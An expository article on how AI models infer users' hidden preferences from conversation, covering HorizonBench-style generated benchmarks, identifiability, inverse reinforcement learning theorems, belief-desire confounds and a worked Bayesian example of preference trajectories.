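# Inferring a user's state from conversation, and generating conversations from known states

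## Hidden user states and what a conversation can establish about them

Conversation logs record what a user and an AI assistant write to each other, often over weeks or months, but not what the user wants, believes or feels. An assistant that tries to suit its user has to infer these states from the words. Researchers who measure how well language models do this can't score the inferences from ordinary logs alone, because they need to know the user's actual state. In 2026, several groups began choosing the user's states first and having a language model write conversations to match.

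One such invented user comes from *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether models keep up with changing preferences. In September she asks for stories when she wants help. Several life events follow, but the conversations that introduce them do not name a new preference. In December she asks the assistant for "a confidence jolt". Either a story or a short list of steps would be a natural reply. *HorizonBench* counts the steps as correct because, in its records, the events moved her from stories to step-by-step action plans. Somebody who reads only the conversations has to choose between the two replies without those records.

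### States, trajectories and histories

What a user prefers, believes or feels at a given time is the user's latent state, latent because the conversation does not record it directly. Li and colleagues narrow it to preferences. They describe a user by K preference dimensions, one of which might be the structure she likes in a reply when she needs emotional support, and each dimension k takes one value from a finite set V_k. Her state at conversation t is the list of current values:

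u_t = (v_{t,1}, …, v_{t,K})

The list stays the same from one conversation to the next unless a life event changes some of its entries. The sequence u_1, …, u_T is her preference trajectory, which includes when each preference changed. The history H_t = (C_1, …, C_t) is every conversation between the user and the assistant, up to and including C_t. A model receives H_t, but never u_t or a record of which entries have changed.

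Other papers define the user's state more broadly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether assistants detect that their memories are out of date, includes health, location and daily routine. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds moods, current concerns and the user's trust in the assistant. It also lets each assistant reply change the state that follows, whereas in HorizonBench only life events change the state.

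### From state to words, and from words to state

Predicting what a user in a known state might write is the forward problem, and inferring the state from the user's words is the inverse problem. Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, make the same distinction for statistics in general, between reasoning from a theory to its observable consequences and reasoning from observations to the theories compatible with them. The forward problem can be easy even when the inverse problem has no single answer. For example, it is easy to write a plausible message from a woman who wants an action plan, but a woman who still wants stories might have written the same message.

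Bayes' rule shows what happens then. Take two candidate trajectories, a and b, and a history H:

p(a | H) / p(b | H) = [p(H | a) / p(H | b)] × [p(a) / p(b)]

If both trajectories make the history equally likely, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the reader's odds after reading are the same as the odds assumed before. An inference is underdetermined when two or more answers fit all the available evidence equally well. The reader may still favour one of them, but only because of assumptions about what people are usually like.

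Such assumptions are often good enough to work with. *Where and What* (2026), on assistants that recommend products in conversation, starts from a forward model, which gives the probability that a user with a given target item and state of mind will make particular requests and comparisons. The recommender then runs the model in reverse, checking whether an utterance is more likely to come from someone who wants the item or someone who does not, so its conclusion is as reliable as the forward model.

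Conversation provides poor evidence of a user's state. Chao and colleagues point out that people turn to an assistant at scattered moments, usually because they need something, and that mood, attention and current goals affect how they phrase it. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) call utterances lossy representations of intent, since speakers spend no more effort than they must. Chao and colleagues give the example of a user who says they enjoy cycling to work every day and, months later, reports breaking a leg playing basketball. The second message does not mention cycling, but an assistant planning that week's commute should not suggest it.

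That inference is fairly safe, because a broken leg keeps almost anybody off a bicycle. Concluding that the user no longer likes cycling would be much less safe. The December question requires this less safe kind of inference. No fact of anatomy connects a life event with wanting steps instead of stories, so the answer depends more on assumptions about how people change.

### Too little data, the wrong kind of data, or nothing to find

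There may be too little conversation so far to tell. If the September user writes in January that she wants the steps without the story, that settles the question for practical purposes, but the assistant can also ask her sooner. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) sorts an assistant's evidence about a preference into established, uncertain and revised. In the study, annotators in five languages chose between replies to 500 dialogues. When the evidence was established, they chose a reply that acted directly on the preference 90.4% of the time. When it was uncertain, they did so 8.5% of the time, and most of their choices were split almost evenly between checking whether the preference still held (28.4%), asking for missing information (27.0%) and offering options without committing to one (26.6%). The annotators were judging other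 people's dialogues, but their choices support asking the December user what sort of jolt she has in mind.

More conversation does not always help. Suppose one user enjoys the assistant's stories and another merely puts up with them, and both would thank the assistant in the same words every time. Ten more years of logs would not tell them apart. Statisticians say that a quantity is identifiable when unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would fix it uniquely. Maclaren and Nicholson start from a standard definition in research on causal inference, which carries over to users directly. Write P(u) for the probability distribution over histories that a trajectory u implies, and q(u) for the quantity of interest, say her preference in December. Then q is identifiable if, for any two trajectories u and u′ that the assumptions allow,

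P(u) = P(u′) implies q(u) = q(u′)

The contented user and the polite one break the condition: same distribution of conversations, different preference. Repairing it takes either another kind of data, such as a private rating after each reply, or an added assumption, such as that displeased users sooner or later complain. *An ANOVA Test for Parameter Estimability using Data Cloning* (2013) separates the two troubles in models of dynamic systems. Analysts can check structural identifiability before any data arrive, whereas a practical failure comes from data too noisy to give a useful range. (The proofs that preferences are not identifiable from behaviour under various assumptions come in the next section.)

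Identifiability also doesn't guarantee that a quantity can be estimated reliably from limited data. Maclaren and Nicholson show that the rule for recovering an identifiable quantity can be unstable, so that a slight error in the estimated distribution of the data causes a large error in the answer. Because the number of conversations with any one user is limited, we may be unable to infer the user's state reliably even if it is identifiable.

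A user may also have no settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews sixty years of behavioural research on this possibility. Philip Converse found in 1964 that people who were asked the same question months apart gave close to random answers on several political issues. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People who have no opinion give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Paul Slovic's work describes a milder case, in which people weigh real considerations but form the preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant at that moment. The paper distinguishes both from genuine preferences, which tend to last over time, survive a change of wording and predict later behaviour.

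Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how much this matters in two datasets of people's judgments about AI outputs, of the kind developers use to train models. When they filtered out the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Those judgments are value-laden, and they accept that people probably do hold stable preferences where one reply is clearly better than another. It is hard to say whether a preference for stories over action plans is closer to stable or improvised, and the answer may differ from person to person.

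An assistant may also help create the preference it is trying to detect. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats preferences as something people build by interacting with their surroundings, including AI systems. On that view, three months of stories could be part of why a user wants another one. The notation u_t leaves little room for any of this, because it presupposes that every dimension has a definite value at every conversation.

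*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), a study of predicting neurological recovery after cardiac arrest, distinguishes unknown labels, which more evidence would settle, from unknowable ones, where every way of filling the gap rests on an unverifiable assumption or an arbitrary choice. The distinction matters because collecting more data is worthwhile only for unknown labels.

### What a wrong label does to a score

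Li and colleagues write the value of a reply as a reward, R(x, r; u_t), which measures how well the assistant's reply r, given in conversational context x, fits the user's state u_t at that time. When x is the request for a confidence jolt and u_t contains "action plans", R(x, plan; u_t) is greater than R(x, story; u_t). If u_t still contains "stories", the story gets the higher reward, even though the request and the two replies are the same.

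A model under test must score each reply, s(r | H_t, x), using only the history H_t and the context x. HorizonBench gives the model five replies, each written to express a different value of one preference. It marks the model correct if the model gives its highest score to the same reply as R does, so marking requires knowing u_t.

An evaluator who doesn't know u_t might guess it, and the effect on measured accuracy depends on how the guesses are wrong. Suppose each question has two possible answers and a share e of the labels is wrong at random. A model with true accuracy A then has a measured accuracy of A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e. If one label in five is wrong, models with true accuracies of 80% and 60% measure 68% and 56%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12 but the better model still scores higher.

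Errors in labels for changing preferences are unlikely to be random. The obvious shortcut is to use the user's last explicit statement as the label, which is wrong whenever the preference has since changed. In a test of 100 two-answer questions, 30 of them about changed preferences, a model that always repeats the last statement answers 70 correctly but scores 100 against these labels. A second model that correctly answers 65 of the 70 questions about unchanged preferences and 20 of the 30 about changed ones gets 85 right but scores 75. The evaluator would pick the less accurate model because it ignores changes in preference, the fault the test was meant to catch.

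Similar reversals occur in tasks where an expert can check the right answer, such as turning plain questions into database queries. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that correcting the faulty annotations in a sample of one such benchmark produced a ranking of systems that correlated only weakly with the original. Experts have no comparable way to check a stranger's past preferences.

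If the user would have been happy with either of two replies, labeling only one as correct misrepresents their preference. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proves that making raters choose one option when they find several acceptable loses information, even if the raters never make a mistake. HorizonBench's five-option format also has no option for asking the user, which Dey and colleagues' annotators often preferred under uncertainty.

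### The argument for starting from the state

*HorizonBench*, which Li and colleagues published in April 2026 and revised in November, argues that observational data cannot establish either the reward or the correct reply. Such data consists of conversations recorded as they happened, with no access to the user's latent state u_t and no control over it, so one history can fit several sequences of states. *HorizonBench* instead samples the trajectory of states u_1, …, u_T first and generates the history H_T from it, so the records contain the correct reply to every question.

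A generator, described in its own section, does this by sampling a user's latent states and then having a language model write conversations from them. The states are known by construction, meaning that the generator set them and nobody had to infer them from the text. The designated value is the one recorded as the user's current preference, and the test counts the reply that matches it as correct. For the December user, that reply is the action plan. The story is the outdated option, a wrong answer that matches what she preferred before the change. Li and colleagues call it the pre-evolution distractor. Having both on record makes a diagnostic evaluation possible, one that shows which of several possible failures caused an error. A model that retained the September preference but missed the change should choose the story more often than other wrong answers, while a model that lost the September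 preference altogether should not.

The first part goes too far, because the fact that one history can fit several trajectories does not mean that every history does. When a user writes "no more stories, please", the preference is fairly clear. The claim is strongest for preferences that shift without comment, which HorizonBench sets out to test. Researchers can also collect information about the user's side from real people instead of generating it. Jin and colleagues had 1,058 people note their thoughts privately while they chatted with an assistant.

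When a user's state is "known by construction", we know only what the generator recorded. Wang and colleagues, who use the same reversal to produce training data, say their simulated states are "not measurements of a real user's mental state". A recorded value can also be a bad answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that mislabelled test items most often come from labels that satisfy the benchmark's construction rule without marking the better answer. In one benchmark, the "correct" reply is a forcibly shortened one and the "wrong" reply is a detailed one with a planted flaw, and the shortening can do more harm than the flaw. The corresponding worry about the December user is answerability, because even a careful reader of her history might be unable to arrive at "action plans".

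One claim is that an observed conversation doesn't contain enough information to determine the user's state. The relevant evidence includes mathematical results on identifiability and studies that compare outsiders' readings with people's own reports. Another question is whether generating conversations from known states is a good substitute. The evidence on that includes experiments on generated conversations, tests of whether readers can recover the intended state, and measurements of real users.

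## Mathematical results on inferring preferences from behaviour

Most proofs about hidden preferences concern actions, such as a driver's turns or a shopper's purchases, rather than conversation. Many come from inverse reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning concerned with inferring what an agent wants from what it does. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem for an agent that always acts in its own best interest. Even then, several sets of preferences usually fit the agent's behaviour, though much of that ambiguity is harmless. The ambiguity gets worse when the agent may make mistakes or act on false beliefs, as people do.

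### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

In the standard model, a person faces a series of situations and chooses an action in each, which affects what situation is likely to come next. Textbooks call these situations states, but they are not latent, since the observer can see them. A reward function R assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in each situation, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy π specifies the action the person takes in every situation. For somebody using an assistant, the situation could be the conversation so far and the action could be the next message. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer R from π, or from a record of actions long enough to reveal π, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good π given R.

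Ng and Russell's central theorem, as Amin and Singh restate it in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes every R that fits an optimal agent. If rewards attach to situations, π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_π and P_a are the tables of transition probabilities under the policy and under action a. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the person can expect from each situation by following π. The inequality therefore requires that doing a once and then returning to π never gives a higher expected total than following π throughout. Whole regions of reward functions usually meet this condition, and R = 0 always does, because it gives every choice the same total reward.

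Amin and Singh distinguish the ambiguity that matters from a kind they advise ignoring, which they call representational unidentifiability. It arises because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes which policy is best. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same preferences in different units. They also include the all-zero reward in this category.

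Experimental unidentifiability is the ambiguity that remains when a person's behaviour in one environment fits several rewards that really differ. Suppose a user always reads on a phone and always asks for short answers. She may like brevity, or she may only dislike scrolling. If she also asks for short answers on a large screen, the scrolling explanation looks weak. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose the environments freely needs only a small, logarithmic number of them to recover the reward up to its units, provided the agent isn't wholly indifferent. The proof also assumes the agent behaves optimally in every environment.

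Rewards can also move about in time without changing behaviour. Take any function Φ of the situation and define

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current situation and s′ the next. The person now gains a bonus on entering a situation and pays it back on leaving, so the additions cancel along any course of action, apart from a term that depends only on the starting point. One user might enjoy a clarifying question and be neutral about the answer it leads to, while another is neutral about the question and enjoys the answer. Both would make the same choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the corresponding theorem for agents that choose noisily in one known environment: their behaviour identifies the reward only up to such a Φ. That is no obstacle to predicting what the user will choose, but it leaves open which moment the user enjoyed.

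### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general way to check whether leftover ambiguity is a problem. They treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data that unlimited observation would produce. Two reward functions belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂), and no amount of data from that source can separate members of a group. Whatever the observer wants to work out is another function, g. The source is good enough for that purpose if

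f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

This is the identifiability condition from the previous section, with reward functions in place of preference trajectories.

Suppose three users rate short, medium and long answers. Ana's ratings are (3, 2, 0), Ben's are (3, 0, 2) and Cal's are (0, 2, 3). Data that include only each user's favourite length distinguish Cal from the other two, but not Ana from Ben. That is enough for an assistant that only has to give each user their favourite length. But when a question has no short answer, Ana should get a medium one and Ben a long one, and the data don't show this difference. A full ranking from each user would show it.

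A full ranking still leaves out how much more Ana likes one length than another. Oddly, a less consistent user can reveal more. Researchers often assume that people choose between two options with a probability that depends on the gap in reward:

P(choose 2 over 1) = exp(βG₂) / [exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)]

G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the options, and β sets how consistent the person is. With β = 1, the person chooses the better option 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1 and 95% of the time when they differ by 3, so an observer could calculate the difference from the error rate. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference relies very heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. If real users make mistakes for other reasons, such as haste, the calculated differences will be wrong.

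Skalse and colleagues also show that a reward inferred in one environment may be uninformative in another. Suppose an assistant gives a short answer to a certain request half the time and a long answer otherwise. From how often a user makes the request, an observer might infer that the result is worth 1 to her on average. Both answers could be worth 1, or the short one could be worth 2 and the long one 0. If a new version of the assistant always gives the long answer, the request is now worth 1 to her in the first case and 0 in the second. More generally, they prove that when rewards may depend on what happens next, the inferred reward can take any value in the new environment wherever the probabilities of the outcomes have changed. This limit matters in practice because developers often change their assistants.

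### Planners and rewards

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the person turns preferences into actions, whether perfectly or with a known kind of noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and p, which they call the planner, is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, habits and biases. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if

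p(R) = π

They then make the observer's job as easy as possible by assuming that the observer knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that haven't come up. More watching can't help, because the observer can already predict every action.

Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. So if nothing is known about the planner, behaviour rules out no reward function.

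Take a user who asks for short answers in every conversation. The natural reading is that she likes short answers and goes about getting them sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three further pairs that are compatible with any policy, and they look strange when applied to her:

| Pair | How it produces π | What it implies about this user |
|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | p_π returns π whatever the reward is | She types the request by reflex and doesn't care about anything |
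| (p_g, R_π) | R_π is 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 otherwise; p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward | She values making the request, whatever answer comes back |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | The rewards change sign, and −p_g takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | She hates making the request and always picks what she hates most |

All of these pairs fit every message she has written and predict every message she will write, but they imply different things about what would be good for her. Under the first two pairs, she is already doing as well as she can, so an assistant has nothing to improve. Under the third, she is as badly off as possible, and a helpful assistant would stop her.

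The sign change also works on sensible explanations. For any compatible pair (p, R), the pair (−p, −R) is also compatible, where −p is the planner that treats each reward as its negative. If the best account of our user is that she likes brevity but overdoes it when she is tired, an equally accurate account is that she likes long answers but acts against that preference, and does so more strongly when she is tired.

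Choosing a cautious policy doesn't protect an assistant from high regret either, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst regret any policy could have under any reward function. Every reward function is compatible with the behaviour, so the behaviour can't rule this one out.

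### Why simplicity does not rescue the inference

Some pairs of preferences and decision procedure fit a user's behaviour but seem contrived, such as one in which she hates everything she asks for. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that an observer cannot rule out such pairs by preferring the simplest one that fits, as scientists regularly do with theories.

They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Applying the planner p of the simplest compatible pair to its reward R gives π. The instruction "apply p to R" is very short, so a program for π need be only slightly longer than the program for that pair. A few more short instructions build each pair in the table from π. For (p_π, 0), these could be "always return π" and "set the reward to zero". The program lengths for all three pairs are therefore within a small constant of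 the minimum. The mirror image (−p, −R) of any pair needs only two more minus signs than the original, so the observer can't use simplicity even to determine whether the user likes brevity or hates it.

Program length depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character name. The result holds for languages that can express basic operations briefly, which Armstrong and Mindermann call reasonable. They also conjecture that the pair most people would endorse is much more complicated than the absurd ones. They argue that a realistic planner has to specify every human bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so a description of somebody's behaviour doesn't settle which parts of it are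 irrational. Even without the conjecture, the proven result shows that simplicity does not favour the sensible pair over its opposite.

The observer's prior knowledge rules out the absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann call this knowledge a normative assumption. It is a belief about which rewards a human is likely to have, or about what roughly sensible behaviour looks like, and no observation of the behaviour could supply it. People must share many such assumptions, since they judge one another's motives all the time and often agree. An assistant that infers preferences also uses some, whether or not its developers wrote them down.

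However, assumptions from outside can be wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes ambiguity, where several rewards fit, from misspecification, where the observer has the wrong model of how rewards lead to actions. Most methods assume some form of noisy optimality, which people are known to violate. A common violation is in how people discount future rewards. Standard models weight a reward t steps away by γᵗ, but 1/(1 + kt) fits people's choices better, where k measures how steeply they discount the future.

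Under the second formula, a person can start a plan and then abandon it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone who gets a reward of −1 for buying a gym membership, then −16 for exercising, then 30 from the benefits. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so the person joins. Once they are at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour alone generally doesn't reveal enough about such a person's reward to identify the best policy for them. The user who asks for short answers could be in the same position if each evening she skips explanations that, by the weekend, she would have been glad to have read.

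### Belief and desire

Even a perfectly rational user's preferences can be hard to infer from her requests, because what she asks for depends on what she believes as well as what she wants. Suppose she values the effort of reading a long answer at 2 units, and asks for one only if she expects the extra detail to be worth more than that. If she values useful detail at 10 but thinks there is a 10% chance of getting any, the expected value is 1, so she asks for a short answer. She makes the same request if she values useful detail at 2 and thinks the chance is 50%, because the expected value is again 1. If the true chance is 50%, telling her so would change her request in the first case, where the expected value rises to 5, but not in the second.

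Economists met this problem in experiments with money. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, analyses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as a sign that they value fairness. Manski works out the best offer for six types of proposer, who differ in what they want and in how they expect the other player to respond. For a sum of $10 the offers are:

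| What the proposer wants | Expects acceptance to rise from 50% at $0 to 100% at $5 | Expects it to rise from 0% at $0 to 100% at $5 | Expects it to rise from 0% at $0 to 100% at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest payoff for themselves | $2.50 | $5 | $5 |
| The largest product of the two payoffs | $5 | $5 | $6.67 |

Four of the six types offer $5, and two of those four are selfish, so an even split doesn't show that the proposer cares about fairness.

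The same choice can fit opposite desires. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want Bob's money and expect from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Alice acts sensibly on her beliefs in both cases, so the ambiguity doesn't depend on a backwards planner. Watching her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards would help show which she wants, but only if her wishes are assumed to stay the same from one hand to the next.

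An observer who knows what somebody wants can work out what they believe. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study of professional tennis players that recovers their beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning. The study can safely assume that the players want to win the game being played, and it adds some restrictions on the form their beliefs take. An assistant can seldom be so confident about what a user wants. When a method leaves beliefs out altogether, the inferred reward can absorb them, according to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour. For example, a commuter who wrongly believes that the bus is always late will appear to dislike buses.

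Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that designers of algorithms run into this problem whenever they predict behaviour while hoping to learn about a state of mind. They imagine a smart pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner keeps only small bags of Doritos in the house to avoid eating too many. The pantry detects that the Doritos always run out and orders larger bags. Its predictions of what the owner will eat are excellent, and more data would improve them, but the owner ends up eating more than they want to. The paper compares this with sonar, which can turn echo times into a picture of the sea floor only because physicists know how sound travels in water. Inferring states of mind from behaviour requires a similar account of how those states produce behaviour.

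Manski's own remedy is to ask people for their expectations, as numerical probabilities, rather than relying on choices alone. A later section covers the evidence on whether these reports are better than an outsider's guess.

### A biased user who behaves like an unbiased one

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, October 2026) proved a result of this kind for a user who learns from experience but misperceives it. The user repeatedly chooses among K options, such as different ways of using an assistant. Option k works with probability μ_k, which the user doesn't know. After each try, the user records a success or a failure, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and chooses again by Thompson sampling. This means they draw a plausible success rate for each option from their current beliefs and take the option with the highest draw. An observer sees the choices but not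 the results.

An unbiased user records every result correctly. A user with what Biechy and colleagues call static bias records a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. To that user, option k appears to work with probability

ν_k = uμ_k + v(1 − μ_k)

With u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, an option that works 60% of the time seems to the user to work 51% of the time. Theorem 4.3 shows that this user's choices have exactly the same distribution as those of an unbiased user in a different world, where the options really work with probabilities ν_k. This holds however long the observer watches.

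The proof is by induction on the rounds. Both users start with the same beliefs and an empty record. Suppose their records have the same distribution up to some round. Any given record leads both users to the same beliefs, so they choose each option with the same probability. Whichever option they choose, the next entry is a success with probability ν_k for both. Their records therefore have the same distribution after that round too, and so do their choices alone. Any rule for guessing which user made the choices must then have error rates that add up to 1 across the two users, so it is wrong at least half the time for one of them. An observer who uses Bayes' rule ends with the same odds as at the start.

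The bias can be severe without being noticed. Biechy and colleagues simulated a case with u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, where the user mistakes 70% of successes for failures and 80% of failures for successes. An option that works 60% of the time then seems to work 50% of the time, and one that works 20% of the time seems to work 70%. The user drifts towards the worse option, and an observer who took the choices at face value would recommend more of it.

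The theorem requires both users to start from the same beliefs and choose by the same rule. The misperception must not depend on what the user already thinks, and the observer must not know how well the options really work. In the simulations, an observer who could see the actual results learned to tell the two types apart.

Biechy and colleagues also gave the choice records to Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, and asked it to identify the biased users. On records of 25 to 400 steps, its balanced accuracy stayed between 0.488 and 0.507, where 0.5 is chance. This test checks that the simulation matches the theorem. It doesn't measure the model's skill, because the records contain no information about which users are biased, and even the strongest model available would score 0.5.

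### Which interventions help

An observer who can change what happens to the user can infer more than one who only watches. Biechy and colleagues consider an observer who makes the user's chosen option fail several times in a row, then watches whether the user abandons it. This test detects confirmation bias, a different bias from the one in Theorem 4.3. In their model of this bias, users always register successes, but the more confident they are in an option, the less likely they are to register its failures. An unbiased user abandons an option that keeps failing, while a biased user who starts out confident enough takes the failures for successes and becomes more attached to it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run of failures can distinguish the two with any reliability up to a limit set by that initial confidence.

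In one simulated setting, with a strict standard for separating biased from unbiased users, the test took 16 rounds when the observer could also force the user's choices and 27 when it had to wait for the user to pick the option. An unbiased user experienced about 16 staged failures on average when choices were forced and about 10 when they weren't. Qwen3-4B did better with records of these interventions than without them, but its yes-or-no answers reached only 68% accuracy in the forced version. Its confidence scores were more informative, and at their best they ranked a biased user above an unbiased one 92% of the time.

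Biechy and colleagues do not prove that intervention solves the problem in Theorem 4.3, nor do they prove for any single bias both that watching fails and that intervening succeeds. For static bias with v = 0, where the user misses some successes but never mistakes a failure for one, staged failures cannot distinguish the two candidate users, because both record them as failures. If v is above 0, staged failures carry some information, but the paper doesn't establish how much. For confirmation bias, it is an open question whether watching alone would have been enough. An intervention has to affect the two candidate users differently, so choosing one requires some idea of which explanations it needs to distinguish.

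The test is also unfit for use on real people. Biechy and colleagues write that even 16 failures in a row would drive users away and that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited.

### From choices to free conversation

A conversation usually contains far more evidence than a list of choices. A user can write "keep it short, I'm between meetings", which states a preference and the reason for it. The log also includes the assistant's replies, which show what the user was reacting to. Assistants vary their replies and ask questions, so an ordinary log records some small interventions. Theorem 4.3 covers none of this, so it doesn't prove that chat logs can't reveal preferences.

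The general principle behind it does carry over. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) states it for any archive collected by passive observation. If two possible worlds would produce the same distribution of archives but call for different actions, every procedure that uses only the archive is wrong at least half the time in one of them, and a longer archive doesn't help. The contented user and the polite one from the previous section are such a pair. The paper also lists ways to decide between such worlds: a reliable declaration of the preference, an intervention, or a justified restriction on which worlds are possible.

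A user's statement about their preferences is also behaviour, so it helps only if it is reliable. In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a situation can include the whole history and an action can be a message, so "I prefer short answers" is one more output of π. The planner that ignores its reward can produce that sentence as easily as any other. Treating the statement as evidence requires assuming that people usually mean what they write. This assumption is very safe for preferences about answer length, but less safe when the user has a reason to be polite or when a question prompts a preference that didn't exist a moment before.

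Even a reliable statement applies only to the time when the user makes it. If preferences can change without the user mentioning it, a reader must also make an assumption about how often they change and what changes them. This problem arises with the December user in *HorizonBench*, and asking her would be a far gentler way to address it than staging a series of failures.

These theorems show that indistinguishable users can exist under stated assumptions. Finding out how common they are takes evidence about real people. The ambiguity may also be harmless for the task at hand when every preference that fits the history calls for the same reply, as with Ana and Ben.

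In the planner-reward model, a researcher who generates conversations from chosen preferences sets the reward R in advance, so nobody has to infer it. The planner is whatever the language model does when it writes as a person with those preferences. If real people with the same preferences would write differently, the preference labels are still correct for the invented users, but a model trained on these conversations may infer real people's preferences incorrectly.

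## A worked example of several preference histories behind one conversation

In September the HorizonBench user writes "more stories like that, please", and in December she asks for a confidence jolt. A small illustrative calculation, with mostly invented numbers, shows how many preference trajectories could lie behind those two messages. It assumes that when she needs support, she prefers replies that offer either stories (S) or plans (P). It also assumes that her September message is accurate, so she starts at S. Three life events follow, the first of them a fire at her restaurant. Each event independently flips her preference, from S to P or from P to S, with probability 0.15.

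Li and colleagues set the figure of 0.15 close to a rate they measured in real people. In their generator, it is the chance that a life event changes any preferences at all. When an event does, it changes two to five connected preferences together, so the chance that it changes one particular preference would usually be lower.

### Eight trajectories

Each of the three events either flips the preference or leaves it unchanged, which gives 2³ = 8 trajectories. A trajectory's probability is the product of 0.15 for each flip and 0.85 for each event without a flip. The letters show her preference in September and then after each event.

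| Trajectory | Events that flip it | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| S S S S | none | 0.85³ | 61.4% |
| S S S P | third | 0.85² × 0.15 | 10.8% |
| S S P P | second | 0.85² × 0.15 | 10.8% |
| S P P P | first | 0.85² × 0.15 | 10.8% |
| S S P S | second and third | 0.85 × 0.15² | 1.9% |
| S P P S | first and third | 0.85 × 0.15² | 1.9% |
| S P S S | first and second | 0.85 × 0.15² | 1.9% |
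| S P S P | all three | 0.15³ | 0.3% |

The four trajectories that end in S add up to 67.2%, and the four that end in P add up to 32.8%. A reader who knew all these numbers and reasoned perfectly would therefore answer the December request with a story. In the HorizonBench records, her preference had moved to plans in November, so this reader would pick the outdated option.

The September statement also becomes less informative with each event. After n events, the probability that she still (or again) prefers stories is (1 + 0.7ⁿ)/2. That is 67.2% after three events and 51.4% after ten, when her statement is almost useless for inferring what she wants now.

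### Evidence from December

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a new message. Let L be the probability of the message if she prefers plans, divided by its probability if she prefers stories. Then

odds of P to S after the message = L × 0.328/0.672 ≈ 0.49 × L

If she would be equally likely to ask for a confidence jolt under either preference, L is 1 and the probabilities stay at 67.2% and 32.8%. If she adds that she has only ten minutes, and that remark is twice as likely from somebody who prefers plans, the probability of P rises from 32.8% to 49%. If the assistant instead asks which she would like, and her answer is nine times as likely under P, the probability rises from 32.8% to 81%. To raise it from 32.8% to 95%, her answer would have to be about 39 times as likely under P.

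These ratios have to come from outside the conversation. The recommender in *Where and What* gets them from a language model trained on shopping dialogues. The recommender multiplies the ratios from successive turns and includes a term for how the preference may have shifted between turns. Without the ratios, the share of correct first recommendations on one set of dialogues fell from 38.8% to 31.9%, so even estimated ratios can be useful.

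### Knowing the preference but not when it changed

Now suppose she settles the matter in December and P is certain. Four trajectories remain. The three with a single change have a probability of 33% each, and the one with three changes has 1%. The assistant knows what she wants but doesn't know which event changed it. Further evidence about her preference in December can't help, because all four trajectories include the same preference then.

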